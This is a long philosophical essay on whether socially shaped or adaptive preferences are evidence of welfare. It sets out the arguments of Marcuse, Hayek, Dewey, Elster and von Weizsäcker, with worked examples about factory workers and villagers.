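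But Marcuse also says that social interests impose false needs on people, and Hayek's second argument addresses this. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he denies that any producer can. Each one competes with all the others, buyers learn from their neighbours as well as from advertisements, and every buyer can still choose among the offers. By this reasoning, the cousin's employer can't make him want its motorcycle.

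A defender of Marcuse could reply that competition cancels out only some of the pressure. Rival manufacturers all want the cousin to buy a motorcycle, even though each promotes its own. Hardly any company would make money by persuading him to own less and work shorter hours. This is one way to understand Marcuse's remark that free choice among many goods is not freedom if the goods sustain a life of toil and fear. Hayek thought that other consumers' example influences people much more than any single producer does. But those consumers see the same advertisements and work similar hours, so their example may add to the common pressure. Neither Hayek nor Marcuse measured the strength of this pressure.

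Hayek also points out that people who spend money on status may still have important unmet needs. His example is Europeans who went without enough food to keep up a respectable appearance, and he allows that one may call their effort misguided. So even a firm defender of consumer choice can accept that a socially formed preference may be bad for the person who acts on it, though Hayek objects to letting officials spend the money for her.

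### Whether a preference exists because it serves someone

Another difficulty, raised by Elster, is that a preference may benefit rulers without existing because it benefits them. The labourer's resignation suits her landlord, since contented workers are less likely to ask for higher wages. Yet she may have become resigned because it hurt to keep wanting things she couldn't get. In that case the landlord benefits from resignation he did nothing to produce, and she would have felt the same if a drought had made her poor and nobody had gained from it.

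Elster distinguishes between conditioning people to lose desires they can't satisfy, which he calls manipulation, and people adjusting their aspirations without noticing. He thinks neither leaves a person's wants fully autonomous. His objection therefore doesn't make the labourer's contentment better evidence of her welfare, but it does affect what might help her. If the landlord's speeches made her resigned, contradicting them might help. But if she is resigned because she has no options, contradicting them will probably achieve little until she has some.

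Marcuse has a partial answer, because his explanation doesn't always require someone to be manipulating people. In *Five Lectures* he says that domination has become less personal, and that the whole economic, political and cultural apparatus now dominates people. Even the administrators are caught up in it. His account of leisure also suggests how a want's benefit to the system could help explain why people have it. People who enjoy what they buy go back to work, and their work produces more things to buy. Employers may also prefer to keep workers who like overtime. If these links hold, wants that suit the system will tend to last even though nobody planned them.

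But the links need evidence, and Marcuse mostly asserts them. One could compare workers whose contentment benefits an employer with similar workers whose contentment benefits nobody. If both groups were equally content, the employer's gain would explain little. Marcuse also sometimes blames manipulators, writing that vested interests manipulate needs and that politicians and the mass media systematically promote one-dimensional thought. These claims need evidence about what particular people did and whether it worked.

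### Who may judge?

If people's needs may be false, someone has to say which ones are. Marcuse argues that in the end people must decide this for themselves, but that their answer counts as their own only "if and when they are free to give" it, and not while others indoctrinate and manipulate them. He also says that no tribunal can justly claim the right to decide for them in the meantime.

For now, the cousin isn't free enough to judge his own needs, and nobody else is entitled to judge them for him. Marcuse also sees a practical difficulty. People can free themselves only if they realize they are not free, and the needs they have made their own keep them from realizing it. He asks how such people could create the conditions of freedom by themselves, and he has no clear answer.

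In The New York Review of Books in 1969, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that Marcuse's theory divides people into a majority who cannot perceive their true needs and a minority, including Marcuse, who must voice those needs for them. He added that Marcuse went further in "Repressive Tolerance" by allowing the minority to suppress harmful opinions. MacIntyre objected that nobody can liberate people from above, because treating them as objects of liberation makes them passive. He compared the proposal with the Soviet Union, where a minority claimed to re-educate the majority for its own good. He also thought Marcuse was wrong about the majority, whom he saw as often confused and unhappy but also critical and able to see chances of happiness and freedom.

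MacIntyre expanded his criticism into a book the next year. *Herbert Marcuse* (1970), a notice of the book in the *Review of Metaphysics*, calls it a "stinging polemic" that finds Marcuse mistaken in all his key positions. The book questions Marcuse's standing to tell other people what they truly need. If society has conditioned everyone as thoroughly as he suggests, then it has conditioned him too, and his list of false needs may reflect his own tastes. If he escaped this conditioning, other people presumably can as well.

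The best way to defend Marcuse is to make a weaker claim than he did, that the cousin's satisfaction is poor evidence for the arrangement. A critic can say this without claiming to know what the cousin truly needs, just as a judge who learns that someone coached a witness can disregard the testimony without knowing what really happened. This weaker claim fits the passage on the tribunal and Marcuse's admission that society may contain forces strong enough to break its hold. But it doesn't justify his confident list of false needs, much less suppressing anyone's opinions.

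Marcuse offers a standard for criticizing a society, though he doesn't name a judge to apply it. He starts from the value judgement that human life is worth living, or can and ought to be made so. He then asks how a society could use the resources it has to develop and satisfy people's needs and faculties with the least toil and misery. Critics must answer on empirical grounds, and the alternatives they propose must be within the society's reach. He thinks everyone has an unqualified claim to food, clothing and housing at the level the society can attain, so these needs require no further argument. By this standard, the labourer's claim to enough food doesn't depend on how content she says she is.

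The standard is less secure beyond these basic needs. Parekh, in *Utopianism and Manicheism*, calls the underlying moral theory tentative and inchoate. According to Parekh, Marcuse moves from the premise that life is worth living to a universal right to a full life, and relies largely on Freud's theory of instincts to say what a full life is. Anyone who doubts Freud will therefore want another account of a full life. McNulty's *Marcuse* (2024) introduces and assesses Marcuse's philosophy, and takes it seriously. But *Dense Dogmatism*, a hostile review from the Mises Institute, quotes McNulty as saying that Marcuse doesn't try to defend his most basic socialist premises to people who reject them. A free-market economist may agree that resources should serve people's needs and still think that markets do this best.

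A critic can still investigate some of what Marcuse says. She can find out how many hours of work a society needs to maintain its standard of living, who gains from the extra hours, and whether workers accept them because of what they have learned to buy. The results might give her reason to distrust reports of satisfaction, but they won't show which of the cousin's wants are false. His motorcycle takes him to see his mother and also keeps him working overtime, and Marcuse asks whether anyone can really separate the car as a convenience from the car as a nuisance.

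She could also try to create some of the freedom that Marcuse requires. Suppose the factory cut the working week to thirty hours without reducing pay, and after several years let the workers choose their hours. If most of them stayed at thirty, that would support Marcuse. If most went back to sixty for the extra money, he could say they were still not free, since old habits and the advertisements had remained. MacIntyre holds that a rational person must make clear what evidence would count against her beliefs. By that standard, a follower of Marcuse would have to say before the experiment how much freedom is enough. That is difficult, and Elster admits that he can list many ways in which wants fail to be autonomous but can't define an autonomous want. If the follower sets no limit, the workers' choice can confirm the theory but never count against it.

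## Can a desire be tested by its consequences? Marcuse's objection to Dewey

Dewey thought people could find out whether a desire was worth having without first settling whether it was autonomous. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he proposed that they look into what satisfying the desire would require and lead to, act on what they learn, and see whether they value the result. Marcuse reviewed the book in 1941, when fascist governments controlled much of Europe and many of their subjects appeared to value highly what those governments had brought about. He argued that Dewey could condemn those governments only if Dewey had already decided that freedom was good.

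### How the test works

Elizabeth Anderson, in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Dewey's ethics, illustrates the test with a child who gets an ice cream cone, jumps up and down and says "goody!" The child likes the ice cream but hasn't judged anything. Even saying "I like ice cream" only reports the liking. Judgement begins when someone asks whether the thing is worth liking, given its conditions and consequences. Dewey calls this appraisal, and people usually do it because something has gone wrong.

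Suppose a woman eats ice cream out of habit, gets stomach aches, and learns that she can't digest lactose. She could give up ice cream, take pills with it, or buy a lactose-free kind, so she finds out whether the pills have side effects and how the substitute tastes. She chooses the substitute because it tastes just as good and the pills are a nuisance. She now has what Dewey calls a desire, a liking that includes an understanding of what she is after and why. It also includes a prediction that she will be glad of her choice. If the substitute upsets her stomach too, her prediction was wrong and she has to think again.

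Dewey denies that people can judge ends and means separately, so on his view, when she compared ways of getting what she wanted, she was also judging whether it was worth wanting. In another of Anderson's examples, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. By the time she has worked out how to reach the lake, she no longer much wants to go.

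On this basis, Dewey distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable desires. A desire is unreasonable if it arises casually and the person doesn't revise it in light of the conditions that will determine the outcome. It is reasonable if she forms it by considering "existing liabilities and potential resources". How strongly she feels makes no difference. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, adds that Dewey measured how much a person values an end by the care she takes over the means to it, not by what she says about it. Dewey also held that nothing has value unless it satisfies someone, but that a satisfaction must meet further conditions to count as a value, since something can satisfy people and still harm them, as sweets do when they rot people's teeth.

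Dewey extended the test to the history of a valuation. He thought it obvious that people would revise a standard they had always accepted if they learned that it came from a small group's interest in keeping its privileges, and that those privileges limit what everyone else can want and get. If the labourer found out that a landlord's grandfather had invented the rule that field workers must not sit in his presence, Dewey would expect her to think less of the rule.

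### Marcuse's argument

Marcuse treats Dewey as a positivist, meaning a philosopher who accepts only what observation can confirm. Eighteenth-century positivists, he says, had used reason against the existing order, and when the facts fell short of reason they wanted to change the facts. Their successors made the existing facts the final authority. Marcuse doesn't blame positivists for fascism, and he credits them with defending the freedom to investigate and to withhold judgement. He asks what they could say against fascism if it succeeded. His argument has five steps:

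1. Anyone who applies Dewey's test has to start from the desires people already have. She can set one desire against its costs and consequences, but she measures these by other existing desires.
2. Desires for oppression can pass the test. The people who built the fascist order had weighed their risks and resources, and Marcuse calls their desires "frightfully reasonable".
3. An authoritarian order can satisfy deep and widespread wants, including wants for protection, for power over a helpless enemy and for relief from having to decide things for oneself. People with such wants may learn whose privileges the order protects and go on supporting it.
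4. Those who resist the order can't verify their values. Everything they know about the likely consequences counts against them, and they could test a free society only after winning.
5. Dewey still expects people who learn the facts to turn against privilege. He must therefore have preferred freedom to its opposite before any test.

Step 1 is partly unfair. As Welchman explains, Dewey attacked the idea that our passions give us our values, because what causes a person to act is not yet a reason for acting. He also did not think that deliberation only adds up desires whose weights are fixed. In Anderson's example, a man who has always bought cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews, and he comes to care more about style than he did when he entered the shop. *John Dewey as Critical Philosopher* (2004), a dissertation that defends Dewey against Marcuse and three other critics, finds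 that they often attribute to him positions he did not hold.

But Dewey also admitted that every appraisal stops at something the person already holds dear. The man can question his taste in suits because he takes it for granted that he wants the job. Next month he may question the job, but only by relying on something else he values. This is enough for Marcuse's objection, because if the same society shaped everything the man holds dear, he may be testing each desire against others that are mistaken in the same way.

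Whether step 2 succeeds depends on whose satisfaction counts. A fascist who considers only his own followers may find that everything has gone well. Dewey meant the consequences for everyone. He also wouldn't have accepted pleasure in cruelty as a given, because he thought we must ask whether we could approve of a person who felt it. In an essay reprinted after his death, Dewey (1964) insists on judging means by their actual results, even when people sincerely profess a fine end. A fascist could still ask why he should consider the consequences for everyone.

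Marcuse is more convincing on step 3. Dewey offered no evidence that people give up a valuation when they learn where it came from, and his own psychology suggests that they often won't. He called it magical thinking to suppose that people can change a habit by willing it, without knowing what would change it. After a lecture on the landlord's grandfather, the labourer might be indignant but still stand up whenever the landlord came in. This is a problem for Dewey's hope that people will revise their desires more than for his test, because a desire can fail the test even if the person keeps it, as when a smoker knows what cigarettes do and keeps smoking.

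Step 4 raises a difficulty, because some choices don't allow a trial. Hilary Putnam (1992), in *A Reconsideration of Deweyan Democracy*, a largely sympathetic account of Dewey, takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's example of Pierre, who must decide during the Second World War whether to join the Resistance or stay on the farm with his ageing mother. A parent who is unsure about a school can try it and move her child if it goes badly, but Pierre can't test his choice that way. Putnam thinks Dewey's advice to experiment is little help to him, and turns to the older pragmatist William James, who held that a person may act ahead of the evidence when a choice is forced, matters deeply to him and can't be settled by intellect. Scientists do this too. Max Planck championed Einstein's theory of relativity before he could give an experimental reason for preferring it to Henri Poincaré's, and told his colleagues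 that he found it more congenial.

James gives the resister permission to act, but that doesn't verify the resister's values. Values that nobody can test today may still be testable later. Marcuse himself had written in a slightly earlier review, published in English as *Herbert Marcuse's "Review of John Dewey's Logic"* (2010), that a hypothesis about society may be meaningful even when it can't yet be verified. In the 1941 review he goes further, saying that if the resisters lose, "the world, and not their values, will have been refuted". A follower of Dewey could agree that defeat alone doesn't refute the resisters' values, just as a government that burns down a laboratory doesn't refute the hypothesis under study there. But if no outcome could count against those values, Marcuse has put them outside inquiry, and a fascist could claim the same protection for his own.

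### Freedom as a condition of the test

The best reply to step 5 is that Dewey did not need to add freedom to his test, because nobody can carry out the test without freedom. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug works has to hear from the patients it harmed as well as those it helped, and she has to know how people do without it. If the manufacturer locks up everyone who complains and bans all other treatments, the remaining patients' praise is almost no evidence that the drug works. A fascist government likewise jails or kills the people who would have reported bad results and forbids the alternatives, so the contentment of the rest doesn't show that its experiment has succeeded.

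Putnam finds this argument in Dewey's work as a whole, and states it as the claim that intelligence can be fully applied to social problems only in a democracy. He uses it against social scientists who say that outsiders shouldn't disturb women in traditional societies. Putnam says these scientists in effect treat the women as satisfied and blame whoever makes them discontented. He calls the scientists the true paternalists. He thinks the women should know about other ways of living and be free to find out by trying which is better. He doesn't want anyone to impose the change, and quotes Dewey's warning that benefactors fail when they leave the people they help passive.

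Inequality distorts the evidence outside prisons too. Festenstein sets out Dewey's reasons for thinking so in *Does Dewey have an “epistemic argument” for democracy?*. Experts who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Privileged people blame the misery of the poor on laziness or improvidence, and the belief lasts because it is convenient. The poor have too little time and access to learn what they might otherwise want. In *The Democratic Conception in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey adds that people who deal only with their own group never develop some of their abilities. A labourer, for example, can't report how she would like work that uses a talent she has never discovered.

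Marcuse said that Dewey's preference for freedom came before all testing. A Deweyan can answer that it came before any particular test, but not before all experience. According to McDonald, Dewey thought people arrive at a general end such as health by falling ill, finding out what helps, and in time forming an idea of health that guides them in later cases. People could have come to value free speech in a similar way, after seeing what happens to a country where everyone is too afraid to tell the minister that the harvest has failed.

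The reply works against anyone who defends a social order by pointing out that the people living under it are content. He is appealing to evidence, so he can't object when others ask how he got it. *A Call for Inclusion in the Pragmatic Justification of Democracy* describes a stronger version of the reply, which holds that even an opponent of democracy unknowingly affirms democratic principles as soon as he asserts that his beliefs are true.

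That version claims too much, because some rulers don't care whether their beliefs are true. Festenstein notes that Dewey's argument about experts applies only to administrators who want to know what the public needs. A tyrant who wants obedience can get the information he needs from the secret police. Putnam doesn't claim to convert the tyrant. He thinks Dewey was giving reasons to a community already disposed to listen, which is a more modest aim and probably the only realistic one.

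A person can also hear everyone without caring about everyone. A slaveholder could question his slaves at length, believe all they told him, and use it to get more work out of them. He would have excellent evidence about their welfare but no concern for it, and a wish to know the truth would not give him that concern. Levine, in *democracy as education, education for democracy*, observes that if learning were the whole goal, people could read books or watch nature, but Dewey most valued what people learn by working together. Dewey tried to link learning and concern through his idea of growth. A member of a band of robbers, he said, can use his powers within the band, but only by suppressing others that he could develop in different company. The robber may answer that he doesn't miss those other powers. Festenstein points out that Dewey did not rule out growth at other people's expense, since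 he allowed that a man can grow as a burglar.

Marcuse was therefore right that Dewey relied on a moral commitment his test can't supply, but he misjudged which commitments the test can supply. The test requires free speech and a real chance to try something else, so anyone who wants to know what is good for people has reason to support both. Equal concern for everyone's welfare needs a separate defence.

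### A worker who wants overtime

A woman works on the same motorcycle assembly line as the labourer's cousin. She wants eight hours of overtime every Saturday to buy the large television and sofa that nearly every family in her building already has. Forty Saturdays, or 320 hours, would pay for both.

Dewey considered a similar decision in 1891, when he wrote about a streetcar conductor whose union has called a strike. In the passage, quoted in Moreno's *Dewey's Critique of Marxism* (1985), the man thinks about his work, which is hard but gives him some satisfaction, about his wage and what it buys, including his beer and his pipe, and about what he owes his family. The woman could begin in the same way. Then she would need to find out whether her neighbours still enjoy their televisions a year after buying them, and what the extra shift would do to her back and to the one day she spends with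 her daughter. If she wants the sofa so that people will visit, she would also need to know whether they would come anyway, or whether a second-hand one would do.

Other people's claims count as evidence too. The factory may be using overtime to avoid hiring, or giving the worst shifts to workers who refuse it. Dewey would also ask why the work is so dull that only money makes it bearable. He thought societies divided by class excused such drudgery by treating work as a mere means to later enjoyments.

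She could try the overtime for ten weeks, go without it for ten, and compare. If she ends up exhausted and falls asleep in front of the television, her desire has failed the test. It passes if the Saturdays are easy, she and her daughter enjoy the evenings, and nobody else has a serious complaint. Dewey would then consider the question settled until circumstances change.

Suppose the desire passes Dewey's test. Marcuse could believe everything she says about her enjoyment and still question the standard she used. She found her free Saturdays boring, but her friends were all at the factory and most things to do in the city cost money. She compared her living room with those of her neighbours, who had chosen their sofas after looking at other people's. She tried two ways of living under the same social arrangement, which helped make one of them unattractive.

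Dewey's theory is vulnerable here because he judges a solution by whether it solves the problem as the person understands it. The woman understood her problem as too little money. If she had understood it as too little time, the same twenty weeks might have led her to the opposite conclusion. Dewey would say that she can revise her description, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis when the treatment fails. But her solution worked, so she has no such failure to make her reconsider. On Dewey's account, people start to inquire when something blocks or troubles them, so a comfortable arrangement may never give them the occasion, and this kind of comfort worried Marcuse most.

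Marcuse's objection affects some of her evidence more than the rest. She can tell that her back hurts even if she learned from the neighbours how big a television should be. If the extra shift is ruining her health, Dewey's test can show it however many advertisements she has seen. The test is weakest when the shift deprives her of opportunities that nobody around her has had. She depends on other people to learn about these, such as a colleague who turned the overtime down and is glad of it, or a sister in a town where the factories close on Saturdays. She would learn more if the whole factory had a thirty-hour week, because her friends would be free too.

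### Where Dewey and Marcuse agree

Neither Dewey nor Marcuse would take the worker's request for overtime, or her satisfaction with the new sofa, as proof that the factory's hours are good for her. Both would ask what else she could have had and who benefits from the present hours. Neither would let an official answer for her, because Dewey thought people had to share in forming the aims of any reform meant to help them, and Marcuse denied that any tribunal had the right to decide what they need.

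They also agree that argument alone can't show what a freer life would be worth to her. Marcuse ends his review by saying that people can verify freedom only by exercising it, and that this conviction clearly lay behind Dewey's book. As Putnam reads him, Dewey thought that we don't know what we need or what we are capable of until we take part in deciding how to live. On either view, the woman and her colleagues would learn more about the value of their Saturdays by setting their own hours for a year than by answering any number of questions about how content they are with their current hours.

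## How people stop wanting what they cannot have, and whether that discredits the preference

The woman on the assembly line can't set her own hours. If that never changes, she may stop wanting free Saturdays after a few years because it hurts to keep wanting what she can't have. This can happen even if no custom favours overtime and no company profits from the change. Jon Elster analysed this process in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He uses "adaptive preferences" for the preferences it produces, while many later writers use the term more broadly.

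### The fox and the utilitarian

Elster begins his chapter on the subject with La Fontaine's version of the fable. A fox almost dying of hunger sees ripe grapes high on a trellis. He wants them but can't reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

Elster questions the utilitarian practice of judging an arrangement by how far it gives people what they want. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian would find no loss of welfare, since the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced he would never get them. Elster finds it hard to justify the exclusion by the fox's preferences when the exclusion produced them.

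Economists usually describe a choice by a person's ranking of the options and, separately, her feasible set, which contains the options open to her. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster calls the theory built on this pair the thin theory of rationality. It requires consistency, and the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour meets that requirement. Elster's broad theory also requires beliefs and preferences themselves to be rational. A belief should rest on the available evidence, and a desire should be autonomous.

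The fox's desire falls short of that standard because the options available to him have shaped his ranking. He wants grapes he can't have, and the gap between wish and reality causes a pain that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. In Elster's account, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes it, the fox then unconsciously loses the desire in reaction to this pain. He believes his new opinion is a judgement about the grapes themselves. Psychologists have looked for this process in experiments, but Elster's argument requires only that it be possible.

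### Other ways to lose a desire

A mechanic in the motorcycle factory used to want to be a foreman. The managers turned him down three times, and now he doesn't want the job. If the refusals gradually made him stop wanting it without his noticing, his preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. But he could have reached the same preference in several other ways.

He might have changed his ranking because he learned what the job is like. Perhaps he stood in for the foreman one summer and hated disciplining his friends. In that case, he would have turned against the job even if the managers had been eager to give it to him.

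The mechanic might have realized that his wish to become a foreman was making him miserable, and deliberately set out to take more interest in the work he had. Elster calls this character planning, and the Stoics and Buddhists recommended forms of it. He adds that character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people with sour grapes lower their opinion of what they can't. They often lower it further than they need to, as the mechanic would if he came to despise all foremen.

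In precommitment, the preference comes first and leads the person to remove the option. Suppose the mechanic always preferred evenings with his children and refused the foremen's training course so that nobody could tempt him later. He can't be a foreman and doesn't want to be one, just as in the adaptive case, so a survey that recorded only his wishes and his prospects would yield the same results for both.

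The managers might also have manipulated him, for example by giving talks about how lonely and overworked foremen are. Elster's warning against inferring manipulation from who benefits applies here too. However, Schliesser, in *Jon Elster's Sour Grapes*, criticizes part of Elster's argument against explaining things by their consequences.

Finally, the mechanic might be rationalising. He tells himself that foremen earn hardly more than mechanics, which a look at the pay scale would disprove. His belief about the job has changed, but he may still care as much about pay and rank as before. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, points out that the fox in the fable also does this, since he comes to believe something false about the grapes. One can also read the fable as a change of taste, in which the fox knows how sweet the grapes are but no longer likes sweet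 things. Elster's challenge to utilitarians depends on this second reading, because a utilitarian who discounts preferences based on false beliefs can already deal with the first.

Breakey adds another possibility, resignation, which is easy to confuse with all of these. Some resigned people still want something but have stopped treating the want as a reason to act, because they have learned that nothing they do makes any difference. Others have learned, from insults or moral teaching, that their wishes don't count. A resigned mechanic would still rank the foreman's job first if anyone asked him in a way he took seriously, so he is unhappy and his preference hasn't adapted.

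### Whether the desire comes back

Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking what happens when the option is restored. A preference that adapted to the lack of an option should change back when the option returns, whereas people don't usually unlearn what they have found out. If the managers offered the mechanic the job and he accepted at once with delight, he had probably not learned of any reason to refuse it. Breakey explains such quick reversals by supposing that the person wanted the job all along. On this account, he masked the desire by scorning the job and dwelling on its defects, and he can stop doing both as soon as he no longer needs to.

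Restoring an option to see whether people want it again is more informative when the desire returns than when it doesn't. A mechanic who still refuses may have learned something, or he may be refusing out of long habit, like the labourer who stays away from the new evening school. Sometimes nobody can restore the option. A desire can also return just because the option is new, since some people want whatever is new.

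In his essay "Sour Grapes", Elster turns the idea into a condition for autonomous wants. For any two options *x* and *y*, a person who strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she faces one feasible set must not strictly prefer *y* to *x* when she faces another. A change in her options may still turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference. The fox breaks the condition if he prefers grapes to blackberries when he can reach both, but blackberries to grapes when the grapes are too high.

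As it stands, the condition also discredits preferences that are not suspect. A villager who moves to the city and finds that she now prefers it to village life has reversed her ranking after her options changed. The condition therefore needs an exception for people who change their minds because they learned something, and the best evidence that she did would be that she kept the new ranking after moving back. Elster also offers a simpler test. If a villager wants to stay and knows that she is free to stay and free to leave, her wish can't be a response to having no choice.

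### When each way of life has its own supporters

Adaptation most undermines preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare when people are comparing whole ways of life. Suppose the 1,000 adults in a region could either all work small farms or all work in factory towns. Whichever arrangement they live under, 900 of them come to prefer it.

| | Prefer X | Prefer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Living under X | 900 | 100 |
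| Living under Y | 100 | 900 |

An economist who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible would satisfy 900 people under either X or Y. Asking how strongly people feel won't help the economist choose if the strength of their feelings has adapted as well. A vote would keep whichever arrangement was already in place, so the region will probably stay with the one it started with, and its governors can truthfully report 90 per cent support. A preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* concludes that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't decide what to do by aiming to satisfy them.

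One could ask people who have lived under both arrangements which they prefer. If most of those who moved from X to Y prefer Y, and so do most of those who moved from Y to X, they have probably learned something about the two lives. Their answers are less useful if people prefer whichever arrangement they live under now, because then the answers depend on which came last.

Preferences can still rank some arrangements. Suppose that under a third arrangement, Z, a landlord owns everything, and that most people living under Z would rather live under X, even after years of getting used to Z. Suppose also that people living under X prefer it to Z. Both groups then favour X. Adaptation makes people favour what they already have, so it can't explain why those living under Z prefer X.

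### Von Weizsäcker's improving paths

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker accepts that nobody can compare X and Y directly using preferences that have adapted to each. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he proposes asking whether a person could get from one to the other by steps she would welcome as she took them.

In his model, a consumer's tastes depend on what she has consumed. Let *x* be the list of quantities she consumes and *q* the state of her tastes. Her tastes change according to

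d*q*/d*t* = *Qx* − *αq*

where *Q* describes how each good influences her tastes and *α* how fast old influences fade. If she consumes the same things for long enough, her tastes settle at *Qx*/*α*, and von Weizsäcker says that they have adapted to *x*. Her utility *U*(*x*; *q*) shows how she ranks baskets of goods while she has tastes *q*. He refuses to compare utilities across different tastes, since they are the utilities of different preferences.

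Von Weizsäcker calls a moment an improvement for a person if, by her tastes at that moment, her present basket of goods is at least as good as the ones she had just before. He compares it only with earlier baskets because she knows her past and can't fully predict her future tastes. On an improving path, every moment passes this test and the last step is a definite gain. His one assumption that spans different tastes is that a person would choose an improving path over staying where she is, even knowing that her tastes will change on the way.

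An example with invented numbers shows how such a path can settle a comparison that the people at either end cannot. A villager scores each way of working by taking the number of days a week she would spend in the factory and subtracting half the square of the difference between that number and the number she is used to. While she works only in the fields, she scores the fields at 0 and four factory days at 4 − 8 = −4, so she prefers the fields. If she were used to four factory days, she would score them at 4 and the fields at 0 − 8 = −8, so she would prefer the factory.

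Now suppose she can change by one day at a time. If she starts in the fields, one factory day scores 1 − ½ = ½, which beats 0 for staying. Once she is used to that, two days score 1½ against 1 for staying put, and each further day up to four is also an improvement. Dropping from four days to three would score 2½ against 4, so she refuses. There is therefore an improving path from the fields to the factory but not back.

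Von Weizsäcker's theorem generalizes this. Under his assumptions, a single function *V*, which does not change with her tastes, gives *y* a higher value than *x* exactly when an improving path leads from *x*, with tastes adapted to *x*, to *y*. The same function describes what she buys in the long run, once her tastes have adjusted to prices and income. An economist can therefore still speak of progress. In a later draft, *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis stays valid if and only if preferences are adaptive.

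Adaptation, the source of the problem in Elster's account, helps here because it supports the key assumption that improving paths never lead back to where they started. People whose tastes adapt resist change, so each step has to offer enough to overcome their resistance, and a series of such steps can't end up back at the beginning. People who always want what they don't have could go round in a circle, feeling better off at every step. Von Weizsäcker observes in a later book that such people are easier to exploit. A dealer could sell one of them the same two motorcycles in turn forever, charging a small fee each time.

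Von Weizsäcker also assumes that a person facing given prices with a given income will in the long run buy the same things whatever tastes she started with. Two sisters, one raised under X and the other under Y, would then have to end up living alike if they had the same income and faced the same prices. But X and Y were troubling partly because people might stick to the arrangement they knew even when both were available. If upbringing has that lasting effect, the theorem doesn't apply.

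His result also depends on continuity, and he says it doesn't simply carry over to goods that come only in whole units. The villager reached the factory because she could go one day at a time. If the factory hired only people who would work four days and live in its dormitory, she would refuse to go, her sister in the factory would refuse to leave, and there would be no path by which to rank the two lives. Many disputed arrangements are like this. For example, a country can't easily give women the right to divorce in small steps, letting people get used to each one.

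When von Weizsäcker extends the model to many people, a path counts as an improvement if nobody loses by their own current tastes, even if the labourer gains a little and her landlord gains a great deal. He acknowledges that accepting this means assuming away envy. A reformer who wants to take land from the landlord will find no improving path to that outcome.

The theorem also doesn't show that adapted tastes deserve respect, because it assumes that a person's tastes at each moment are the right ones to use at that moment, whatever produced them. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, goes further and argues that adaptive preferences are a precondition for stable and legitimate institutions. That may well be true of stability, but Marcuse complained that people come to accept an arrangement because they live under it, and he would hardly think their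 acceptance made it legitimate.

### Two people who gave something up

A trainee pilot loses most of her sight to an untreatable disease. Two years later she no longer wants to fly and is training as a physiotherapist. A cleaner at a motorcycle factory asked for a raise in each of his first three years and got nothing. He now says he isn't bothered about money, although his rent is as high as ever and his daughter needs a dentist. Both stopped wanting something after finding they couldn't have it, yet most people would trust her new preference more than his. If a preference's history can discredit it, something in these two histories should explain the difference.

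Elster's condition doesn't explain the difference between the pilot and the fox. The pilot preferred flying to physiotherapy when she could do both and now prefers physiotherapy, so she has reversed her ranking just as the fox did. Elster would exempt her if she had planned the change, but suppose she didn't, and her wish to fly faded while she was busy with other things.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as what remains after removing the desires that faulty processes have shaped. Colburn argues that we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes are faulty. He also finds three ways of distinguishing adaptation from character planning in Elster's work and thinks all of them fail.

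One proposed difference between adaptation and character planning is that adaptation is purely causal, but character planning has causes too. Another is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way most people come to want food or sleep, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while a planner shapes hers by what she wants to want. Colburn answers this third proposal with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who has learned to believe she ought to be obedient would rather not wash the dishes, but she wants not to have such disobedient wishes and suppresses them without noticing. What she wants to want has shaped her preference, and she seems less autonomous as a result.

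Colburn argues that adaptation works by covert influence. An influence is covert if the person is necessarily unaware that it explains her preference, and she has not decided on such a preference for herself. Ordinary ignorance of an influence doesn't make it covert, since most people don't know where most of their tastes came from, but many could find out and keep the taste. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he admitted that he called them sour only because they were out of reach.

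The pilot can say, "I stopped wanting to fly because I can't see," and still prefer physiotherapy. Her preference passes Colburn's test because it doesn't depend on its cause staying hidden from her, even if she didn't notice the change at the time. The cleaner's preference may not pass. If he said aloud, "I stopped caring about money because they wouldn't give me any," his indifference might disappear, which would mean the influence was covert. But he might also say it and remain indifferent. His preference would then pass the test, although his wage and the dentist's bill would be the same as before.

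### Whether they would stand by it

Even a preference with a bad history may deserve respect. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, and knowing that her preference had never been autonomous would not console her.

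Donald Bruckner, whose defence of adaptive preferences Breakey discusses, looks at whether a person would keep a preference, not how she got it. On his test, an adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it on reflection, even if she has never examined it. Amy and the pilot both pass this test.

Breakey explains why someone in the pilot's position would have good reasons to endorse the change. Drawing on the Stoics and Epicureans, he argues that an unattainable desire causes anxiety and then disappointment, that some desires are unpleasant simply to have, and that a hopeless pursuit takes time and effort that could go toward other desires. He calls giving up a desire for these reasons Hellenistic adaptation. He thinks it can happen almost without reflection, or through ordinary acts like burning an old lover's photographs, and he sees no reason to deny that it can be autonomous.

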